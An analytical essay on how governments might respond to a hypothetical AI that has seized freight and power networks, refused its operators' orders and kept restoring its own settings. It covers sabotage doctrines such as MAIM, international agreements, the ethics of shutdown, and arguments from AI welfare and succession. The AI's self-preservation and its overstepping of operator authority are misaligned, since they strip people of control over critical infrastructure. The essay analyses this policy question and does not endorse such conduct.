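| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

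The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to help it close networks. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that China attacked, a 30% chance that terrorists did and a 30% chance that an AI did. Any plan they choose would then have at least a 60% chance of targeting the wrong attacker. Officials might also feel the most pressure to act, rather than wait for better evidence, when they know the least. Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

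The participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. On Monday, governments could begin similar work without first agreeing on what the AI's goals are.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also damage the human power grid. They wanted to understand the AI's motives and find a way to communicate with it.

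They also lacked much of what a smaller response would have required. Participants doubted that the government could shut down robots and vehicles on a large scale, and they didn't know which ones to shut down. Many of these machines might be imported, so officials would need help from foreign manufacturers. Some participants wanted physical off-switches, because a compromised machine might not respond to a remote command. Two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems of putting switches in so many products.

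The government also had too few people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, since most people with that skill work for AI companies. Participants wanted communications that the AI couldn't compromise, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis. All four groups thought they would need to work with China against a rogue AI, and that a private channel to Beijing should exist beforehand.

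Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought people might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to recover. If many citizens supported the AI, telling people to destroy machines might also set neighbours against each other.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials lack than of what they would choose. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in a single run. Everyone played an American official, so nobody represented the Chinese government or a company reluctant to switch off its product. A week into the scenario, participants also learned who was responsible for the attack. OpenAI took nine days to link an attack on one company to its own agents, so a week is probably optimistic for a worldwide attack.

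### How an attack on the AI could look to a neighbour

Suppose Washington decides that the freight-and-power AI is hostile and Beijing doesn't. The United States releases hunter programs to find and delete the AI's copies, and some of these programs spread to computers in China. Chinese officials see foreign software breaking into their power companies. The United States also puts its forces on alert to deter anyone from taking advantage of the confusion. Chinese officials might take all this for the start of a war.

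American diplomats could explain that their only target was the AI, but a government planning a surprise attack would say the same. If the AI ran the networks that carried the explanation, it could also delay the message or forge a different one.

Even a peaceful measure could harm another country. If one country disconnected its part of a shared grid, its neighbour might lose the electricity it imported and have to black out a city. The neighbour might agree to the plan if it had a week's notice to start its own power stations.

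Governments could reduce these dangers by acting only on their own territory, at an agreed hour, with observers from other countries present. But arranging this would take time and more people would know the plan, so governments might have to choose between surprising the AI and warning each other. Envoys could carry one-time pads between capitals in advance, so governments could at least discuss the plan without the AI reading it.

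### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments would avoid many of these problems if they stopped a dangerous AI while its developers were still building it. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states would try to do so. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The attacks grow more severe in steps:

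1. Spies learn about the project from its staff's messages and devices.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training process, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to things that have nothing to do with AI.

The prospect of sabotage is supposed to deter states from starting such projects. In a made-up example, a project costs 10 and has a 30% chance of producing something worth 100. Its expected value is 30, so a government would pay for it. If rivals had an 80% chance of wrecking it, its expected value would fall to 6, which is less than it costs, and the government should drop it.

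Rival governments have two reasons to act before a superintelligent AI project is finished. If its developers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, they may be able to dominate everyone else. A government that fears both outcomes has reason to act even if it doesn't know which is more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues particularly fear what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI takes over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

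An unfinished project is also easier to hit than an AI that has spread. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Attacking an AI at this stage would not cut power to hospitals, but it might start a war. Suppose sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping a hostile AI and would otherwise leave a world worth 0.98. Under the wait-or-act model, sabotage would be justified once the chance of hostility reached about 2%. If one successful attack in five led to a war that left a world worth 0.2, that threshold would rise to about 19%. Attacking early is therefore attractive only if states can keep sabotage from escalating into war.

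### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr points out that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and argues that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because hackers could corrupt data or disrupt cooling instead. This is a fairly good reply to Mazarr if a rival has one large project, but it is less convincing if the rival can start again at another site the next month.

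It is also unclear when a state should attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. A state that attacked early might start a war over an ordinary product, but if it waited, its rival might become strong enough to stop the attack. He and two colleagues earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would be almost paranoid in watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

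Full automation of AI research would be a clearer threshold than superintelligence, but companies might approach it gradually too. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to set out the steps of escalation in advance and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might eventually check a company's code and report only whether the company had followed the rules. States might accept such inspections if the alternative was sabotage, but companies would have to let software that a rival wrote, or at least trusted, examine their most valuable secrets.

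Without inspections, a rival might miss the project. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could learn enough at most companies through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. But the spies would learn only what the staff knew. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood the importance of their agents' message board, and a foreign government reading the leaders' messages might have missed it too.

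It is also hard to deter anyone with secret sabotage. Developers who blamed a software bug for a ruined training run would try again. If the hackers revealed what they had done, the other government would have a reason to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve this by making each state's willingness to sabotage common knowledge while keeping some of the attacks hidden. This might work, just as drivers slow down where they know there are hidden cameras, but a government that suspected sabotage after every failed training run might retaliate for an ordinary bug.

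Mazarr also thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM depends on states being able to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues reply by citing the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences to keep themselves vulnerable. Both accounts are accurate, but a nuclear attack would have meant deterrence had failed, whereas MAIM might need repeated sabotage to keep working.

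### Riding out the danger

AGI Rideout is a more defensive strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They don't aim to win the race to human-level AI or to slow it down. They hope that a country able to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic over one, and that the rival would gain less by attacking.

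Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Above all, they would protect their infrastructure and train people to cope when it failed.

Most of this would also help against a rogue AI. Hospitals with their own power and dispatchers who can work by hand are useful whoever causes the blackout. But both plans would also protect the AI industry, and Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and defending parts of it. If the freight-and-power AI ran in fifty hidden and well-defended data centres, it would be harder for China to destroy, and perhaps for the American government too. MAIM would have the opposite effect, because under it, states would leave their data centres exposed.

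The better strategy therefore depends partly on whether governments have more to fear from each other or from their own AI. They might avoid the worst of this conflict by defending data centres against outsiders while keeping manual power switches that the AI couldn't disable.

### Can the leading state promise restraint?

A state that seemed about to win the race could try to reassure the others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They say this strategy deserves consideration alongside others, but don't claim it is the best.

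The United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. But the gains from dominating the world might far outweigh the embarrassment, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary. The promise would also have to survive changes of government, and even leaders who mean well today might change their minds once they had overwhelming power. A weak AI that promises to stay peaceful has the same commitment problem.

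Patell and Guest think a stronger approach would be to make domination difficult or impossible, though much of what this would require is speculative. They also point out that rivals may need only partial reassurance. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it first, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 10%. If American promises cut the 40% chance to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

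These promises address only half of the fear behind MAIM. Even if Beijing believed that Washington would use a superintelligence kindly, it could still worry that Washington would lose control of it. To reassure Beijing, the United States would have to show that its AI was safe, perhaps by letting Chinese experts examine its safeguards.

### An agreement to stop development

States could remove both fears by agreeing not to build a superintelligence yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and recruit other countries. It would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

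The agreement would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, was trained with about four times the upper limit. Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory onward, and anyone with more than 16 leading chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building.

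Developers keep finding ways to train better AI with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit on training calculations gets weaker over time. If the number of calculations needed for the same result halved every year, then after four years a training run at the limit could match one that uses 16 times as many calculations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, but inspectors would find research harder to check than a building full of chips.

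Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues also worry about secrecy, which is why much of their plan consists of inspections. They admit that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

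They argue that a halt has to be global. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Some contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues) think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI and suggest arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

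A ban on training would come too late by Monday, because the freight-and-power AI has already been trained, but the list of chips could still help. Governments that knew where nearly every powerful chip was would know which buildings to search for copies, and would have inspectors who had already visited those buildings. Even a halt that collapsed after five years might leave people better able to find an escaped AI.

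### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, after several years of trying, the United States and China agreed on a much more modest measure, a way to warn each other about AI accidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Later that year, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They began discussing an emergency channel again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

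Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip controls out of the talks. The White House announced an agreement five days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The two governments agreed to create a channel for incidents and hold a separate dialogue about risks and benefits.

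The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a warning might be due whenever an AI agent broke into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in the same article, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital.

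Neither rule would clearly cover the freight-and-power AI on Monday. It has refused orders, but its operators gave it their passwords and it has hurt nobody. A better rule might also require a warning when a company can no longer switch off an AI, even if nobody has been hurt.

Triolo also said that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. In the Medicare breach, for example, a hotline between leaders would have been useless for the nearly three months before OpenAI told the Australian agency, because the leaders had nothing to pass on.

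Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Six days later, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

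When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed not to launch major military operations without human involvement. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) don't mention the incident channel, so it may not have been set up yet.

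The military promise could help in a crisis, because a person might hesitate where an automatic system would retaliate against what looked like an attack. But neither country can easily check whether a person made the other's decision. A person who relied on an AI for information might also approve whatever it recommended.

A working channel could let American officials tell Chinese officials which data centre they were going to cut power to, and when, before they began. It wouldn't make the two governments agree about the freight-and-power AI. Chinese officials might believe the Americans if earlier warnings about smaller incidents had proved true, so both countries have reason to start using the channel while the incidents are still minor.

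## Would it be right to attack or restrain an AI that has harmed no one?

Even if the US and Chinese governments agreed on which data centre to disconnect, disconnecting it might still be wrong. The freight-and-power AI has hurt nobody, and most writers on the ethics of war condemn attacks on people who are not yet dangerous but might become so.

### Walzer's test of a sufficient threat

The best-known modern test of when a state may strike first comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He rejects attacks that are "merely preventive in character", because they kill soldiers who were doing nothing wrong and might never have threatened anyone. But he doesn't think a state has to wait until an attack is imminent. It may strike when it faces a *sufficient threat*, which means that:

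- the enemy clearly intends to injure it;
- the enemy is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous;
- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Under Walzer's test, boasts and insults don't count, and neither does an ordinary arms build-up unless it breaks an agreed limit. He contrasts this with the looser test of Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, who gave weight to a neighbour's growing power, its past ambition and its refusal to offer guarantees.

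On Monday, waiting is dangerous because the AI gets harder to stop each month. But it has shown no clear intention to injure anyone, and it is running the grid, not preparing to cut off power. Its growing power and refusal to take orders would have worried Vattel. Walzer would want more specific evidence, such as the schedule for blacking out hospitals that engineers might intercept on Thursday.

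Walzer's main example is less favourable to the AI. In May 1967, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't intend to start the war, since it would have won a great victory just by keeping the straits closed and its army in place. He still considers Israel's attack legitimate, because Israel couldn't keep the reservists it relied on in uniform for long, diplomacy was failing, and accepting the new situation would have left the country open to attack at any time. He concludes that states may use force against threats of war when holding back would seriously risk their territory or political independence.

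The freight-and-power AI may also prefer to keep what it has taken without a fight, and people are exposed for as long as it holds the power stations. But Nasser had said what he wanted to do to Israel, and the case for attacking first would have been much weaker if he hadn't. Walzer also prefers measures short of war if they are likely to be about as effective. If crews could retake the power stations by hand, governments would have no right to bomb data centres instead.

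### The usual objections to preventive war

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice, partly because the evidence is poor. He thinks an attack in progress matters largely as evidence that harm is likely to follow, and that other evidence, such as a diary in which somebody plans a murder, could be equally good. But intentions are private, and states are especially hard to predict because their leaders disagree and come under conflicting pressures. He writes that the ethics of preventive defence would be profoundly different if people had an "intentionometer" that infallibly detected intentions.

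Engineers may be closer to being able to measure an AI's intentions than a government cabinet's. Copies of an AI with the same weights are less likely than ministers to disagree with one another, and interpretability tools like Anthropic's already give a partial view of a model's internal activity, though not a fully trustworthy one. But an AI that means no harm today could still change its plans.

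Preventive war also harms innocent people. Most of the soldiers it kills have threatened no one, and some would have left the army before any aggression began. Erasing an AI's copies kills no soldiers, so if the AI has no moral standing, this objection applies only to harm to the people around it, such as the technicians in its data centres and the patients who rely on its electricity.

Finally, other states would abuse a rule that allowed preventive attacks. McMahan observes that most people believe any threat to their own country is unjust and any threat it makes is justified. The American government defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by citing weapons that didn't exist. It also cited Iraq's recent wars and hostile language, although critics could say the same of the United States. Similarly, if a rule permitted attacks on dangerous AI, a government could justify bombing a rival's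 AI company by claiming that the company's AI was rogue.

If anyone may strike first against somebody who might later destroy them, the AI may also strike first against the governments that are discussing how to erase it. Those governments could reply that they only want their power stations back, but that would be untrue if they also planned to erase an AI that means no harm.

### When the loss would be permanent

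McMahan lists three conditions under which many people would accept a preventive war. There must be compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, defence must be impossible or much harder later, and peaceful means must have failed or seem bound to fail. The prospect of permanent disempowerment meets the condition about later defence. A government that underestimates an ordinary rival can usually rearm or find allies, but it couldn't recover from underestimating an AI that became self-sufficient.

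Israel faced a similar deadline in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The reactor was about to become active, and bombing it after that would have released dangerous radioactive material. Israel chose a Sunday, when it expected the French engineers to be away. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the attack was legitimate, though it was clearly illegal.

Israel could name the event after which it would be too late. Governments could do the same if, for example, the AI's first power plant without human staff was due to open in March. Without such an event, a minister could describe any month as the last chance, so the argument from permanence makes a rule allowing preventive action easier to abuse.

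Permanence also doesn't show that the AI is hostile. It gives people a reason to act on weaker evidence, but they still need some. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that pre-emptive war differs from preventive war in how certain the coming violation of rights is, not in how soon it will happen. By that standard, a strike today could be pre-emptive if engineers had found a firm plan to cut off the hospitals in two years, while a strike based on a vague fear about tonight would be preventive.

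People might also live in comfort under the AI for centuries but never govern themselves again. Walzer allows states to fight for their political independence even if fewer people would die if they surrendered, so preventing that loss of self-government can justify some deaths, but it is much harder to argue that it justifies millions.

### The people a shutdown would kill

If a government shut down its own grid, most of the people it killed would be its own citizens. Some would be on ventilators at home, some would miss dialysis, and others would have heart attacks and be unable to phone for help. If a week without power killed one person in 10,000, to use an invented figure, a country of 60 million would lose 6,000 people. The real figure would depend heavily on the season and on how well hospitals had prepared.

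The government wouldn't intend these deaths. In the just war tradition, deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend are less wrong than deliberate killing, but the attacker must still limit them and have a goal important enough to justify them. Most of the victims would never have agreed to the risk.

One argument for a shutdown that would kill people is that they would have agreed to it if asked beforehand. Suppose a worldwide shutdown would kill 3 million of the world's 8 billion people but cut the risk that the AI kills everyone by 0.2 percentage points. If the deaths fell at random, each person would face about a 1 in 2,700 chance of dying from the shutdown, but would avoid a 1 in 500 chance of being killed by the AI. Most people would probably agree to that.

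But some people would be much more likely to die than others. A dialysis patient might have an even chance of dying, while a farmer with her own well and generator would be in little danger. The patient could reasonably refuse to accept that risk. If governments first gave generators to the clinics that needed them most, they would save lives and spread the remaining risk more fairly. People in a neighbouring country that lost power as a result would have even more reason to complain, because they had no vote in the country that ordered the shutdown.

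### Proportionality when the alternative may be extinction

An attack is *proportionate* if the harm it does isn't excessive compared with the harm it prevents. McMahan notes that we have to discount the size of a threat by its probability. The threat of extinction is enormous even when heavily discounted. The 0.2-point reduction in risk could come from a 1% chance that the AI would kill everyone and a 20% chance that the shutdown would stop it. The shutdown would then save 16 million lives on average. A government that looked only at this average could justify killing 15 million people to prevent something that was 99% likely never to happen. If it also counted future generations, it could justify almost any number of deaths.

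Even Walzer relaxed his usual limits when the stakes were high enough. Hendrickson points out in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer reluctantly approved of nuclear deterrence, which rested on a threat to kill millions of civilians. But unlike deterrence, a worldwide shutdown would kill people even if it worked perfectly.

Governments should compare the shutdown with their next best option as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that cutting power at the data centres known to run the AI had a 15% chance of stopping it and would kill 1,000 people. That would save 12 million lives on average. The worldwide shutdown would save another 4 million on average, but it would kill almost 3 million more people. If its chance of success were 18% instead of 20%, it would save only 2.4 million more, which is fewer than the extra deaths. Nobody could estimate these chances accurately enough to tell 18% from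 20%, so governments would have to guess whether the extra lives saved by the worldwide shutdown would outnumber the extra deaths.

The shutdown might also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, by provoking the AI or starting a nuclear war. If it had a 1 in 500 chance of causing extinction this way, it would save nobody on average. The possibility of extinction therefore justifies accepting considerable harm, but it isn't a reason to choose the most drastic measure.

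### If the AI has interests of its own

All these calculations leave out the possibility that destroying the AI would matter to the AI itself, and not only to people. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will by 2050. Some of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that moral standing depends more on having real goals or desires than on having experiences. On that view, the freight-and-power AI's persistence in restoring its own settings might be evidence that it has moral standing.

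According to the same review, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) identify a structural tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Many safety measures that developers use on AI would be wrong to use on a person. For example, developers often deceive a model about its situation to test how it behaves.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate the tension with Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers want to be sure she is safe, so they confine her, watch her thoughts, let her believe she has escaped, and delete the versions that behave badly. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the developers may wrong her, including wrongful destruction and wrongful confinement.

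Emma's developers can't easily claim to be acting in self-defence. She poses no immediate threat, and Bradley and Saad compare deleting her to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could be misused. The developers also knowingly created the danger. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of the reply that her treatment is the lesser evil, because people have often used that excuse to harm outsiders to benefit their own group. They think the burden is on the developers to justify such treatment, though they don't claim that it could never be justified.

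The freight-and-power AI is in a weaker position than Emma because it has taken something. McMahan thinks people who are responsible for an unjust threat become *liable* to defensive force, meaning that proportionate force doesn't wrong them. His example is a violent man who holds his wife captive for two days and will probably try to kill her later. The captivity alone wouldn't justify killing him, but it makes the later attack more likely and is evidence of it, so the captivity and the probable attack together can justify killing him.

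The AI's hold on the grid likewise makes it easier for the AI to attack people later. If it understands that the power stations aren't its own, it may be liable to the force needed to take them back. It isn't yet liable to be destroyed, because people have little evidence that it plans anything worse. The company that built the AI may have a poor claim to self-defence, but a hospital patient who had no part in building it has a much better one.

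Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's is enough to require a justification. Suppose the freight-and-power AI has 100,000 running copies and there is a 1% chance that each matters as much as a person. Erasing them all would then be as bad, on average, as killing 1,000 people. This could settle a choice between two otherwise similar plans, but it wouldn't outweigh a serious risk of extinction. The figure of 1,000 depends on every copy being a separate individual. If they are all one individual, erasing all but one might kill nobody.

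Concern for AIs isn't necessarily a reason to let one take power. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?*, an online discussion, reports researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. An AI that controlled the world's computers could create and delete other AIs as it liked, and might care about them less than people would.

### Destruction, confinement and a reversible pause

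McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy who has committed no crime but has a rare combination of genes that gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, even with the best treatment. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life if nothing milder would protect them. Isolating him would still wrong him, and society would owe him compensation, perhaps including a life as normal and happy as possible. Killing him would be wrong even if it protected people more reliably, though it might be proportionate if nothing else would work at all.

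If the AI has a similar moral status, governments should destroy it only when no form of confinement would work. They would also owe something to an AI they confined and later found to be harmless, perhaps computing power for its own projects and a way to challenge its confinement. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting an AI's behaviour could itself harm it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that an AI's welfare-like states may affect how safe it is. If so, treating a confined AI well could make it less dangerous.

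Engineers could also pause the AI, which nobody could do with the boy, by stopping all its copies and saving their weights and working memory. A paused AI presumably experiences nothing, so it wouldn't suffer as a prisoner might. If investigators cleared it, engineers could restart it from where it stopped.

But pausing an AI forever differs little from destroying it. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed an AI's backups. A government could set a date to review the pause and give the stored copies to a body with no financial interest in the outcome. The government would also have to guard the copies, because a thief could restart one.

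Unless dispatchers were ready to take over, pausing the AI would cause the same blackout as destroying it, which might kill people even if the pause did the AI little harm.

### Richard Sutton's case for AI successors

Some people doubt that humans should insist on staying in charge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (which trains machines by trial and error), thinks that AIs or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed people. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

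1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton encourages people to see this as a success. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people design AIs, and those AIs will design others. He considers this shift one of the great stages in the history of the universe, alongside the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. People can choose to think of AIs as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve.

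He also thinks humans would show a kind of entitlement by demanding that the future always suit them because they were here first. Humanity's record is far from perfect, and people who try to decide the whole future end up fighting over it. They would do better to focus on their own goals and families. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he would treat some AIs more as citizens than as tools and considers it unethical to treat powerful AIs as mere slaves.

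Even if all four of Sutton's steps are right, they don't show that this AI should have the power stations this year. Sutton also says that change should be voluntary. In his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends decentralised cooperation over centralised control based on fear. By these standards, governments shouldn't erase an AI merely because they fear it, and a single AI shouldn't hold a continent's power stations against people's wishes.

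### Self-government and unknown values

People could object to being ruled by a benevolent AI even though it might run the world better than they do. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can change his mind. On this view, people are less free from Monday onward even if the AI never cuts off any houses.

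Sutton points out that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. But voters can sometimes remove a bad government, and dictators eventually die. An AI with thousands of copies might never lose power through an election or death.

Pettit's idea can also be a reason to protect the AI. *If future AI may possess welfare interests* applies it to humans' power to retrain, reset and delete AIs. If the freight-and-power AI has interests, owners who can switch it off whenever they like have arbitrary power over it. A fairer arrangement might require a court's approval to erase the AI, while still requiring the AI to hand back the power stations when its operators ask.

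The other main objection to accepting a successor is that nobody knows what it would value. Patel accepts Sutton's four steps, but says that people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they expected it to be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. Similarly, a Russian who wanted the tsar gone in the 1900s should have asked what would replace him. Patel thinks people should treat AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning their whole lives.

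Sutton questions whether there are universal values to teach, and expects each generation to seem strange to its parents. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as expecting superintelligent AI to be an "unalloyed good". This is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which he accepted that succession could turn out well or badly.

The comparison with children also makes the problem look easier than it is. Children inherit human brains and grow up among people, so even rebellious ones have a lot in common with their parents. An AI successor might care only about moving freight efficiently, and might move it for a million years without anyone, including the AI, enjoying the result. But if people can't tell whether the AI would be a good successor, they also can't tell what they would lose by erasing it, so they could pause it and decide later.

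### Which facts would change the verdict on Monday?

Given what people know on Monday, governments would be justified in taking back the power stations without first proving that the AI is planning an attack, provided that dispatchers and backup generators are ready. It would be wrong to kill thousands of patients to recover stations that are working normally, or to erase every copy of the AI on suspicion. Further discoveries could change these conclusions.

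| What people discover | How the moral case changes |
|---|---|
| The AI has scheduled a blackout of every hospital | An attack is defensible if nothing milder would stop the blackout |
| The AI will be self-sufficient by March | People may take greater risks to restrain it, but still lack evidence that it is hostile |
| Crews can cut power to the data centres without blacking out towns | A national shutdown is no longer justified |
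| The AI probably suffers when confined | A pause is better than long confinement |
| The operators had been trying to black out a city full of protesters | The AI was right to refuse that order, and its other refusals look less suspicious |
| Voters approved the AI's control of the grid and can still withdraw it | The objection from self-government is much weaker |

People would have to be able to reverse the vote. If they voted to give the AI permanent control, they would also be deciding for children who had no say. And if the AI ran the networks that carried the news during the campaign, nobody could be sure the vote was free.

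Governments could also learn something by making the AI a fair offer. They could promise to preserve its copies, let independent experts review the case within a year, and keep the hospitals supplied during the handover. An AI that feared for its patients or its own survival would have less reason to refuse this offer than it had on Monday. If it still refused and gave no good reason, governments would have a stronger case for using force, though the AI might have refused because it didn't believe their promises.
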